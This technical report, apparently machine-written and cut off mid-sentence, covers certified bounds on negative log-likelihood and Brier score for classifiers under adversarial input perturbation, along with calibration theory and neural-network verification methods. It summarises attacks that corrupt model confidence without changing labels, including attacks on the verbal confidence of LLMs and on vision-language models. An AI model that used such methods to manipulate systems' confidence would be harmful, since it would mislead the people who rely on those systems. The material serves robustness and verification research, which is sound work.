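# Certified bounds on negative log-likelihood and Brier score for classifiers under input perturbation

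## Class probabilities, scoring rules and perturbed inputs

An image classifier assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list. Users often look only at the most probable class, but its probability helps them decide how far to trust the answer, for instance whether a doctor should look at a scan again. Small changes to a picture, often too small to see, can alter these probabilities. Most research on robustness concerns whether such changes can flip the predicted class. Certified bounds on probability scores instead concern how bad the probabilities can become under any change up to a stated size.

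A small perturbation can make a classifier's probabilities much worse without changing any of its predicted labels. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) tested ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The network gave every image the same label as before, so its accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its average negative log-likelihood rose from 0.963 to 3.237 and its average Brier score from 0.336 to 0.718. Both are penalties for bad probabilities, so higher is worse.

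The attack computes, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the network's confidence in its prediction. It then shifts every pixel to lower confidence if the prediction is right, or to raise confidence if it is wrong. Whenever the predicted label changes, the attack halves the step and tries again. In one example, an attacked EfficientNet was more confident that a picture of binoculars showed a tank than it was about a picture of an actual tank.

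### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The resulting probabilities are positive, sum to one and keep the order of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

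Take three classes and logits (2, 0, 0). Since e² is about 7.389 and e⁰ is 1, the probabilities are 7.389/9.389 and twice 1/9.389, or about (0.787, 0.107, 0.107). Suppose class 1 is correct. Writing y for the correct class, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

NLL = −log p_y

with the natural logarithm, which here gives −log 0.787 = 0.240. It is zero when the correct class gets probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The other probabilities do not enter.

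The Brier score uses all of them. It is the squared distance between the probability vector and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

Brier = (1 − p_y)² + the sum of p_k² over all other classes k

The Brier score for the example is 0.213² + 0.107² + 0.107², or about 0.068. The worst possible score is 2, which occurs when a classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class.

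Suppose a small change to the picture moves the logits to (0.5, 0.4, 0). The probabilities become about (0.398, 0.360, 0.242). Class 1 is still the most probable, but the NLL rises from 0.240 to 0.921 and the Brier score from 0.068 to 0.550.

A score alone also does not show whether the predicted label is right. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) discusses a correct three-class forecast with a Brier score of 0.653. If the true class is 2, the forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) narrowly picks the wrong class but has a better score of 0.520.

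### What makes a scoring rule proper

This report bounds negative log-likelihood and the Brier score because both are proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes a forecaster who states probabilities p and receives a penalty S(p, y) once the outcome y is known. Suppose the forecaster believes that the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty under q than q itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast, including any that exaggerates or hedges, has a higher expected penalty.

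For the Brier score a line of algebra shows this. If outcomes follow q, the expected score of the forecast p equals

the sum of (p_k − q_k)² + the sum of q_k(1 − q_k)

The second sum does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Similarly, the expected NLL exceeds its value at p = q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is positive unless p equals q.

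Absolute error, the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (coded 1 or 0), is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has probability 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 receives only 0.30. A forecaster can therefore lower the average penalty by overstating certainty.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. We therefore can't choose a rule just because it is proper, or use a worst-case bound on NLL in place of one on the Brier score.

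### More than one Brier score

Authors use the name "Brier score" for several quantities. Galil and El-Yaniv report the version above, summed over classes, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives its range as 0 to 2. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides the sum by the number of classes. The *brier_score_loss* function in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, by default halves the sum for two-class problems and leaves it unchanged for three or more classes.

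Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, use a top-label Brier score. It ignores every class except the predicted one and takes the squared gap between the confidence and the correctness of the prediction, where correctness is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its range is 0 to 1. The same forecast, (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), gets quite different numbers:

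| Version | Range | Score if class 1 is correct | Score if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over classes | 0 to 2 | 0.068 | 1.429 |
| Divided by K = 3 | 0 to 2/3 | 0.023 | 0.476 |
| Top-label | 0 to 1 | 0.045 | 0.619 |

Dividing by K rescales the score by a fixed factor, which a reader who knows K can undo. With two classes, the summed score is exactly twice the top-label score, but with three or more, no fixed factor relates them, because the summed score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. In the table, the ratio is 1.5 in one column and 2.3 in the other.

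The top-label score is also not proper for the full probability vector. If the true probabilities are (0.55, 0.45, 0), an honest forecast has an expected top-label score of about 0.25. The forecast (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) gets a lower (better) expected score of about 0.12, even though its most likely class never occurs.

Ahmadian describes a released implementation that mixed the two conventions by combining a penalty designed for the summed score with the averaged score. This made the penalty tens to hundreds of times larger than necessary. Below, "Brier score" without qualification means the summed version.

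### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To estimate it, Emde and colleagues follow common practice and sort the predictions into bins by confidence. They take the absolute difference between the mean confidence and the fraction of correct predictions in each bin, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

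Attacks that change no predicted labels can also ruin calibration. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) used such an attack to lower the confidence of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy stayed at 0.881 while mean confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.465, and the ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.540. The final ECE is larger than the 0.416 gap between accuracy and mean confidence because ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

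NLL and the Brier score are easier starting points for worst-case guarantees than ECE, which is computed over a set of predictions. Both scores are defined for a single image, so the worst case can be bounded separately for each image. Their averages also partly reflect calibration.

### The worst case over a perturbation set

To state that problem, one first has to say which changes count. The perturbation set contains all the inputs that an adversary may substitute for the original input x*. Usually it is a ball of radius ε:

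B(x*, ε) = all inputs x whose distance from x* is at most ε

The meaning of the radius depends on how distance is measured. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel, so every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change in one pixel leaves less room for changes in the others. Radii in different norms can't be compared directly, just as Brier scores under different conventions can't.

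With p(x) for the probabilities that the classifier gives to input x, the problem is then

maximise S(p(x), y) over all x in B(x*, ε)

where S is the NLL or the Brier score. The label y stays fixed while x varies. This builds in an assumption, that no change within the ball alters what the picture really shows. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after every pixel has moved by 1% of the brightness range, but at a large enough radius the assumption fails and the maximum loses its meaning. The maximisation does not require the predicted class to survive. It covers inputs that flip the prediction as well as those that only distort the confidence.

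Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) posed this problem for NLL and the Brier score in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work directly on the robustness of such uncertainty metrics, especially for deep ensembles. As related work, they named an upper bound on confidence by Bitterwolf and colleagues, for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and a general framework by Berrada and colleagues that could in principle cover these scores but gave no explicit formulation for them. Galil and El-Yaniv had measured both scores under attack two years earlier but did not prove bounds on them.

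A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv found that an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks was more robust to attack than a single ResNet50. But even an attack they computed using other networks, without access to the ensemble's weights, raised the ensemble's NLL from 0.883 to 2.000 without changing its accuracy.

### Attacks from below, certificates from above

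Finding the exact maximum is hard. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels (28 by 28), so an ℓ∞ ball around it has 2^784 corners, and the worst input need not be at a corner. Even checking properties of the logits, before softmax is applied, is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, researchers compute lower and upper bounds on the maximum.

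An attack searches the ball for an input with a high penalty. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the penalty, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. The final input is in the ball, so its penalty is a lower bound on the true maximum. A low result is only weak evidence that the maximum is low, because a better search might have found a higher penalty.

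A certificate is a proved upper bound on the worst score that any input in the perturbation set can produce. The proof tracks ranges of values through the network. These ranges always contain the true values but may be wider than necessary, so the bound may overstate the worst score. Most certificates in the literature cover only the predicted class. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, call this a critical omission, since a model can keep giving the right label while its confidence drifts arbitrarily far in either direction.

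Wei and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the worst-case average NLL of a deep ensemble of five small networks on MNIST. With no perturbation, the average NLL was 0.105. When each pixel could change by up to 2/256 of the brightness range, PGD found inputs that raised the average to 0.202, and the best certificate showed that it could not exceed 0.251. These results don't show how much of the gap between the bounds comes from PGD missing worse inputs and how much from the certificate being loose.

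## What a bound on the worst score says about confidence and calibration

A label certificate guarantees only that a network's predicted class won't change, so it barely limits the network's confidence. If a ten-class network predicts the right class, the probability of that class can lie anywhere from just over 0.1 to 1 without changing the label. Attackers have exploited this to manipulate the confidence of many kinds of network.

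### Attacks that keep the label

An attacker has to push an input across the boundary between two classes to change its label, but can distort confidence just by moving the input towards or away from that boundary, so a smaller change can do a lot of damage. Galil and El-Yaniv showed this with EfficientNet on ImageNet, using the same pixel limit of 0.005. Almost all of the 20% of predictions in which the attacked network was most confident were wrong. Overall accuracy was still 77.67%, so a user would have done better to keep a random selection of the network's predictions than the most confident ones.

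Emde and colleagues extended this attack to four versions. The attacker either raises or lowers a probability, which can be that of the true class or that of the predicted class, and stops before the label changes. They attacked a ResNet50 on ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 2/255, or two brightness levels. They then measured the calibration error using bins that each held the same number of predictions:

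| Attack | ECE, standard training | ECE, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the true class | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the true class | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% |

Lowering the true class's probability hurts the standard network most because correct predictions lose confidence while wrong ones tend to gain it. Raising it has the opposite effect and improves calibration.

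The last column is for a network that Emde and colleagues trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The worst attack adds only 4.5 percentage points to this network's error, compared with 43.5 for the standard network. But without any attack, the adversarially trained network's error is more than twice the standard network's. The adversarially trained network was probably underconfident, since raising its confidence in every prediction nearly removes the error.

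Other evidence on adversarial training is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNet that had seen attacked images in training. At a radius of 0.005, their attack raised its average NLL from 1.009 to 2.537, compared with 2.837 for an ordinary EfficientNet under attack. The training scheme aimed to improve accuracy on normal images, which may explain why it protected so little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration, but only for a small group of similar networks. Across a broad collection of image classifiers, it made calibration worse. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at the spread of the probabilities exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that withstood standard attacks.

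Newer work has found the same weakness outside image classification. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They changed only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel, and required the answer to stay identical. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Across four models and three sets of questions, the median for each of seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and 0.09 or lower afterwards, so the models were nearly always more confident in their wrong answers. The attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker without this knowledge, tested on two of the measures, still brought the result below 0.5, the level of chance.

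Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked graph neural networks in *The Confidence Trap*. These models classify the members of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. Adding or removing a few links substantially raised their calibration error while preserving accuracy. A fraudster might connect to trusted accounts, for example, to make the system more confident that the fraudster's account is legitimate.

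Low confidence is also a poor sign of an ordinary attack. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used confidence to tell clean images from attacked ones. At a radius of 2/255 it did worse than chance (0.37, where 0.5 is chance), because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence. Checking whether the prediction stayed the same after mild changes, such as blurring or a slight rotation, worked much better (0.83). An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then succeeded much less often.

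### Confidence stated in words

Language models can also state their confidence in words, for example by adding "80%" to an answer. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked such statements in Llama-3 and GPT models with typos, synonyms and added strings of words. The strongest attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. Typical effects were smaller. Swapping in synonyms lowered stated confidence by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over two models, three question sets and four ways of asking. These attacks often changed the answer as well, so they are weaker evidence that confidence can change while the answer stays the same.

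Persuasion can have similar effects. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that confidence fell over several rounds of persuasive conversation before models changed their answers. Asking models to state their confidence made them easier to sway in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. By contrast, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable under ordinary rewording of the prompt, though less so in smaller models. Average behaviour under harmless changes is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

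The bounds on NLL and the Brier score do not cover confidence stated in words, which is generated text and not a softmax output.

### From a score to the correct class

Suppose a certificate proves that the NLL of one image is at most B for every input in its perturbation set. This part derives what that bound implies about the predicted probabilities, using short algebra from the definitions and no published theorem.

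Since NLL is −log p_y, the correct class always keeps a probability of at least

p_y ≥ e^(−B)

If the bound B on the worst-case NLL is below log 2 (about 0.693), the true class has probability above one half throughout the perturbation set. No other class can match it, so the prediction is always correct there. The threshold cannot be higher, because two classes with probability 0.5 each give an NLL of exactly log 2 and a tied prediction.

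The corresponding limit for the Brier score is 1/2. If the prediction is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as large as p_y, so the score is at least (1 − p_y)² + p_y², which is never less than 1/2. The prediction is therefore correct whenever the Brier score is below 1/2. Ahmadian's example of a wrong forecast with a score of 0.520 is close to this limit.

A bound on the Brier score also gives a minimum for p_y. Let t = 1 − p_y be the total probability of the K − 1 wrong classes. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share t equally, and then equals t²/(K − 1). The Brier score is therefore at least t² + t²/(K − 1) = t²K/(K − 1). If the score is at most b, it follows that

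p_y ≥ 1 − √(b(K − 1)/K)

These bounds also limit confident mistakes. A wrong class can never have more probability than t, so an NLL of at most B keeps it at or below 1 − e^(−B). For the Brier score, both (1 − p_y)² and the square of the wrong class's probability count towards the total, so that probability is at most √(b/2). With ten classes, the guarantees are:

| Certified bound | Correct class gets at least | Any wrong class gets at most | Proves the label correct? |
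|---|---|---|---|
| NLL 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.330 | Yes |
| NLL 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.632 | No |
| NLL 2.303 | 0.100 | 0.900 | No |
| Brier 0.2 | 0.576 | 0.316 | Yes |
| Brier 0.6 | 0.265 | 0.548 | No |
| Brier 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.671 | No |

A bound on the worst Brier score above 1/2 does not mean that some attack can flip the label. The true worst score may be lower than the bound, and even a correct prediction can have a Brier score above 1/2.

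Researchers usually report averages over a test set, which give less information about any one image but still limit the number of mistakes. Every wrong prediction contributes at least log 2 to the total NLL, so if the average is at most B, the fraction of wrong predictions is at most B/log 2. For an average Brier score of at most b, the fraction is at most 2b. Wei and colleagues' certified average NLL of 0.251 for their MNIST ensemble thus implies that no attack within 2/256 can make more than about 36% of the predictions wrong. This limit is crude, and counting the images whose own bounds are below log 2 could give a much tighter one.

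### The uniform benchmark

A forecast that gives all K classes the same probability ignores the input, so no perturbation can change it. Its NLL is log K and its Brier score is 1 − 1/K, or 2.303 and 0.9 for ten classes. If a classifier's certified average for either score is above the corresponding value, the certificate guarantees less than this constant forecast achieves.

The benchmark is also exactly what a label certificate is worth when the prediction is correct. The correct class then has the largest probability, which is at least 1/K, so the NLL is at most log K. For the Brier score, expanding the square gives

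Brier = 1 − 2p_y + the sum of p_k² over all classes

When an image is correctly classified, p_y is the largest probability, and the sum of squared probabilities cannot exceed it. The Brier score is therefore at most 1 − p_y, which is at most 1 − 1/K. A score certificate for such an image adds something to a label certificate only if it falls below that benchmark. If the prediction is wrong, a label certificate puts no useful limit on either score, because the NLL can be arbitrarily large and the Brier score can approach 2.

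A score can beat the benchmark and still be poor, especially with many classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the benchmark NLL is 6.908. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on ResNet50 severely degraded the network's confidence estimates, but raised the average NLL only to 3.237, less than half the benchmark. The benchmark is also too lenient when some classes are much more common than others. If 90% of cases belong to one of two classes, a constant forecast of (0.9, 0.1) has an average Brier score of 0.18, while the uniform forecast scores 0.5.

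### From a score to calibration

A bound on the average score also limits calibration error, because calibration error is one of the two parts into which the average splits. Murphy showed this split for the Brier score in the early 1970s, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper scoring rule when the number of classes is finite.

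Take all the cases in which a classifier gives the same forecast p, and let π be the frequencies with which the classes actually occur among them. A calibrated classifier would have p = π. (This is stricter than the usual definition of calibration, since it concerns all the probabilities and not only the confidence.) Within the group, the expected Brier score follows from the formula that showed the score to be proper, with π in place of q:

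the sum of (p_k − π_k)² + the sum of π_k(1 − π_k)

Averaging over all groups gives the decomposition. The first term becomes the squared calibration error. The second, often called refinement, measures how mixed the classes are among cases with the same forecast. It is zero only if all cases that share a forecast belong to the same class.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives the forecast (0.9, 0.1) for 50 images, of which 40 belong to the first class, so the actual frequencies are (0.8, 0.2). The calibration term is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the refinement term is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Their sum, 0.34, is the average Brier score for these images. Nearly all of it comes from the network's inability to tell the two classes apart among these images.

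Since refinement is never negative, the squared calibration error is at most the expected Brier score. The expected NLL is also an upper bound on calibration error, which *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) gives in this case as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual frequencies and the forecast.

Bröcker had weather forecasts in mind, but his proof applies to any joint distribution of forecasts and labels. Suppose an attacker replaces every input with another from its perturbation set, using any rule, even one that depends on the correct label. The new forecasts and the labels also have a joint distribution, so the decomposition applies to them, with the frequencies π recomputed for the attacked inputs. If the expected Brier score is at most b under every such attack, then so is the squared calibration error. This last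 step is elementary and goes beyond what Bröcker wrote.

### From a score to expected calibration error

The more familiar ECE has a similar limit. Let c be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let z be the confidence. The ECE averages c − z within each bin before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative gaps in a bin can cancel. Taking the absolute value for each prediction first can only make the result larger. The mean absolute gap is in turn at most the square root of the mean squared gap, which is the top-label Brier score. Therefore

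ECE ≤ mean of |c − z| ≤ √(top-label Brier score)

This argument works for any choice of bins and any finite test set, whether or not an attack changes labels, so any bound on the top-label score, such as the certified Brier score that Emde and colleagues compute for smoothed classifiers, also limits the ECE. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, proved a longer chain of inequalities for expected values. In their chain, the square root of the ordinary Brier score is at least the calibration error of the full forecast, which is at least the top-label calibration error, which is at least the ECE.

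The square root makes these limits weak. The gap |c − z| is never more than 1 − p_y, so with the earlier inequality an average Brier score of at most b gives

ECE ≤ √(b(K − 1)/K)

With ten classes, a certified Brier score of 0.1 only guarantees that the ECE is at most 0.3. Guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.05 would require a certified score below 0.003.

A bound on the average NLL limits the ECE more effectively than a bound on the Brier score. If the average NLL is at most B, the geometric mean of the correct-class probabilities is at least e^(−B), and their arithmetic mean is at least as large. The average of 1 − p_y is therefore at most 1 − e^(−B), and so is the ECE. Guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.05 this way requires an average NLL of at most about 0.051, which is demanding but far less so than the Brier condition. For the MNIST ensemble, Wei and colleagues' bound of 0.251 implies that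 no attack within 2/256 can raise the ECE on those test images above about 0.22. They did not report this figure either, but it follows directly from their result.

Extending such a limit from a test set to future inputs requires a separate argument, because finite data cannot determine calibration error without further assumptions (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*).

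### Why a high score need not mean poor calibration

A low worst-case score rules out severe miscalibration, but a high one does not show that calibration is poor, because the whole score may come from the refinement term. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that is always 1/2 for an event that happens half the time. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. With ten equally common classes, the uniform forecast is also perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.9.

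A classifier can easily be well calibrated without discriminating between inputs. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) considers a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of "yes" in a set of labelled examples. With N independent labels, the expected squared calibration error is at most 1/(4N), or 0.00025 for 1,000 labels. A developer could thus make a classifier's calibration almost immune to attack by having it ignore the input and always output this frequency. The Brier score and NLL would penalise this, which is appropriate for most uses.

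The two terms can also be hard to separate in practice. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that if every forecast in a sample is different, the calibration term computed from it equals the whole score. Each group then contains one image, and its "frequencies" are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't show how much of the score actually comes from miscalibration.

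Binned ECE avoids this problem by grouping similar confidences, but it misses some errors. If a network makes two predictions with confidence 0.5 and one is right, its ECE is zero while its top-label Brier score is 0.25. The discrepancy can be much larger with many classes. Gruber and Buettner proved that, for a network that can output any forecast over K classes, some distribution of inputs and labels makes the ECE zero while the calibration error of the full forecast is at least √(0.99 − 1/K), or 0.94 for ten classes. Bounding the ordinary Brier score also limits this larger error, whereas bounding the ECE alone does not.

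## From a set of inputs to ranges of probabilities

To bound a score, a verifier first works out which logits the network can produce for inputs in the perturbation set, then which probabilities those logits allow. Both steps use a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains all the true values. The resulting bound is sound, meaning that the true worst case can't exceed it, but it may be loose.

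### Interval propagation

Most verification research studies networks that alternate two operations. The first computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. The second applies a nonlinear function to each sum, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The final layer of weighted sums gives the logits.

The simplest verifiers compute a lower and an upper limit for every value at each of these operations. To find the largest possible weighted sum, they take the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. For the smallest sum, they do the opposite. The ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so they apply it to both limits.

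Take two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between −1 and 1, and a neuron that computes

a = x_1 − x_2 + 1, then h = max(0, a)

Here a lies between −1 and 3, so h lies between 0 and 3. Suppose one of the network's logits is v = h − x_1. Interval propagation puts v between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 + 1 = 4, but its true range is only 0 to 2. For v to reach 4, x_1 would have to be −1 and h would have to be 3, but h = 3 requires x_1 = 1. The method ignores h's dependence on x_1. It makes this kind of error at every layer, so the limits tend to widen quickly as networks get deeper.

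### Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on earlier ones. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. When a lies between −1 and 3, the ReLU's output is at most the chord joining its endpoints, 0.75a + 0.75, and at least a itself. Substituting these lines into the formula for v gives

v ≤ 0.75(x_1 − x_2 + 1) + 0.75 − x_1 = 1.5 − 0.25x_1 − 0.75x_2 ≤ 2.5

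v ≥ (x_1 − x_2 + 1) − x_1 = 1 − x_2 ≥ 0

The range shrinks from [−1, 4] to [0, 2.5], because x_1 now cancels completely in the lower bound and mostly in the upper one.

In a deeper network, methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly start from a logit and substitute such lines backwards, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear function is easy to bound over a ball. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, it can differ from its value at the centre by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In an ℓ2 ball, it can differ by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector.

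*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) explains that when each nonlinear function is bounded by exactly one line above and one below, backward substitution gives the same answer as a general linear-programming solver under mild conditions, but takes much less work. However, the lines depend on limits for each neuron's input, so the method has to run again for every earlier layer, and its running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

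The lower line can be h ≥ αa for any slope α from 0 to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a common rule that picks whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For the neuron above, the area is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1, so the rule picks slope 1, which is the best choice for v. But if the logit were h, slope 1 would give a lower bound of −1, while slope 0 would give the true minimum of 0.

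A newer version of CROWN, α-CROWN, therefore searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. Kern and colleagues extended this search to other nonlinear functions, such as the GELU found in many language models. For any slope, they shift the line just far enough that it doesn't cross the curve, which keeps the bound sound. Their method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

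The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines at once. For the example neuron, it requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ 0.75a + 0.75

The pairs (a, h) that satisfy all three conditions form a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). This is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph from a = −1 to a = 3. Only neurons whose input can be either negative or positive need such a triangle. If the input is never negative, the output equals the input, and if it is never positive, the output is always zero.

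Keeping both lower lines removes the need to choose a slope, but backward substitution no longer works, so the verifier needs a slower, general solver. Wei and colleagues used both methods for their ensembles, first finding limits for each neuron with linear bound propagation and then solving an optimisation problem with triangles.

The triangle still leaves the upper limit of v at 2.5. At x_1 = x_2 = −1, the neuron's input a is 1, so its true output is 1 and v is 2. But the triangle allows an output of 1.5, which makes v 2.5. In larger networks, the triangles also allow combinations of outputs that no single input can produce, because each triangle describes one neuron separately.

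### Splitting into cases, and the state of verifiers

Verifiers can remove this looseness with branch and bound, which treats the two sides of a ReLU separately. If a is at least 0, then h = a and v = 1 − x_2, which is at most 2. If a is negative, then h = 0 and v = −x_1, which is at most 1. The maximum of v is therefore exactly 2. Each neuron split this way can double the number of cases, so in networks with thousands of uncertain neurons, verifiers can split only some of them before time runs out.

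The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with tuned linear bounds and extra constraints that rule out some impossible combinations. It won the annual competition for such tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It also came first of 13 tools in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Both reports still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

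Rounding errors are one difficulty, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. In earlier competitions, a tool could report a property as disproved using an input slightly outside the permitted set. In principle, the judges could then have to accept one tool's proof of a property and another's disproof of it. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the set, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how a particular machine rounds.

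Perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm have been especially hard to handle, because separate limits for each neuron approximate a ball poorly. In 100 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep more of the ball's shape as it passes through the weighted sums. They tested this on several small networks, including one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 32/255, α-CROWN certified the correct label for only 0.5% of the images, while the new method certified 39.5%, or 49% with branch and bound. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 63.5%, so the status of about one image in seven remains unknown.

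### The range of each probability

At the end of this process, the verifier has a logit box: a lower and an upper limit for each logit, valid for every input in the perturbation set. The rest of this section uses one example with three classes, of which class 1 is correct:

z_1 is in [1.5, 2.5], z_2 is in [−0.5, 0.5] and z_3 is in [−0.5, 0.5]

The centre of this box, (2, 0, 0), gives class 1 a probability of 0.787. To see how far that probability can move, divide the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^(z_1):

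p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(z_2 − z_1) + e^(z_3 − z_1))

The probability p_1 rises with z_1 and falls when either of the other logits rises, so it is smallest when z_1 is at its lower limit and the others are at their upper limits. The differences z_2 − z_1 and z_3 − z_1 are then both −1, so p_1 = 1/(1 + 2e^(−1)) = 0.576. When the limits are reversed, both differences are −3 and p_1 takes its largest value, 1/(1 + 2e^(−3)) = 0.909.

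The same reasoning works for the other classes. The probability of class 2 is largest when z_2 = 0.5, z_1 = 1.5 and z_3 = −0.5, and smallest when all three logits are at the opposite limits. Class 3 has the same range by symmetry:

| Class | Smallest probability | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.576 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.245 |

Each of these constant bounds is exact on its own, because some point in the box reaches it. But the bounds can't all be reached together. If classes 2 and 3 both had probability 0.245, class 1 would have only 0.510, which is below its minimum. Wei and colleagues therefore also require the probabilities to sum to one.

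The box itself can be much too large. Suppose any change to the image moved all three logits by the same amount. Then p_1 would always be 0.787, but the box would still give a minimum of 0.576. A verifier can often get tighter bounds by bounding the differences z_2 − z_1 and z_3 − z_1 directly, since the softmax depends only on these. Each difference is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant, so linear bound propagation can bound it the same way it bounds a logit.

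### Why an optimiser needs convex and concave bounds

The constant bounds no longer show which inputs produce which probabilities. This matters most for a deep ensemble, where one input may be worst for the first network and another for the second. Combining each network's worst case then gives a result that no single input can produce. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues put the input, the neurons, the logits and the probabilities into one optimisation problem, so every network has to use the same input.

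Such a problem is tractable if the permitted values form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set. With a suitable objective, any local optimum is then also global, so a solver can stop at the first one it finds. The exact equation p_1 = softmax(z) doesn't give a convex set. With two classes, for example, the softmax is an S-shaped curve, and a straight line between two points on it generally leaves the curve.

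Wei and colleagues replace the equation with a pair of inequalities,

L(z) ≤ p_1 ≤ U(z)

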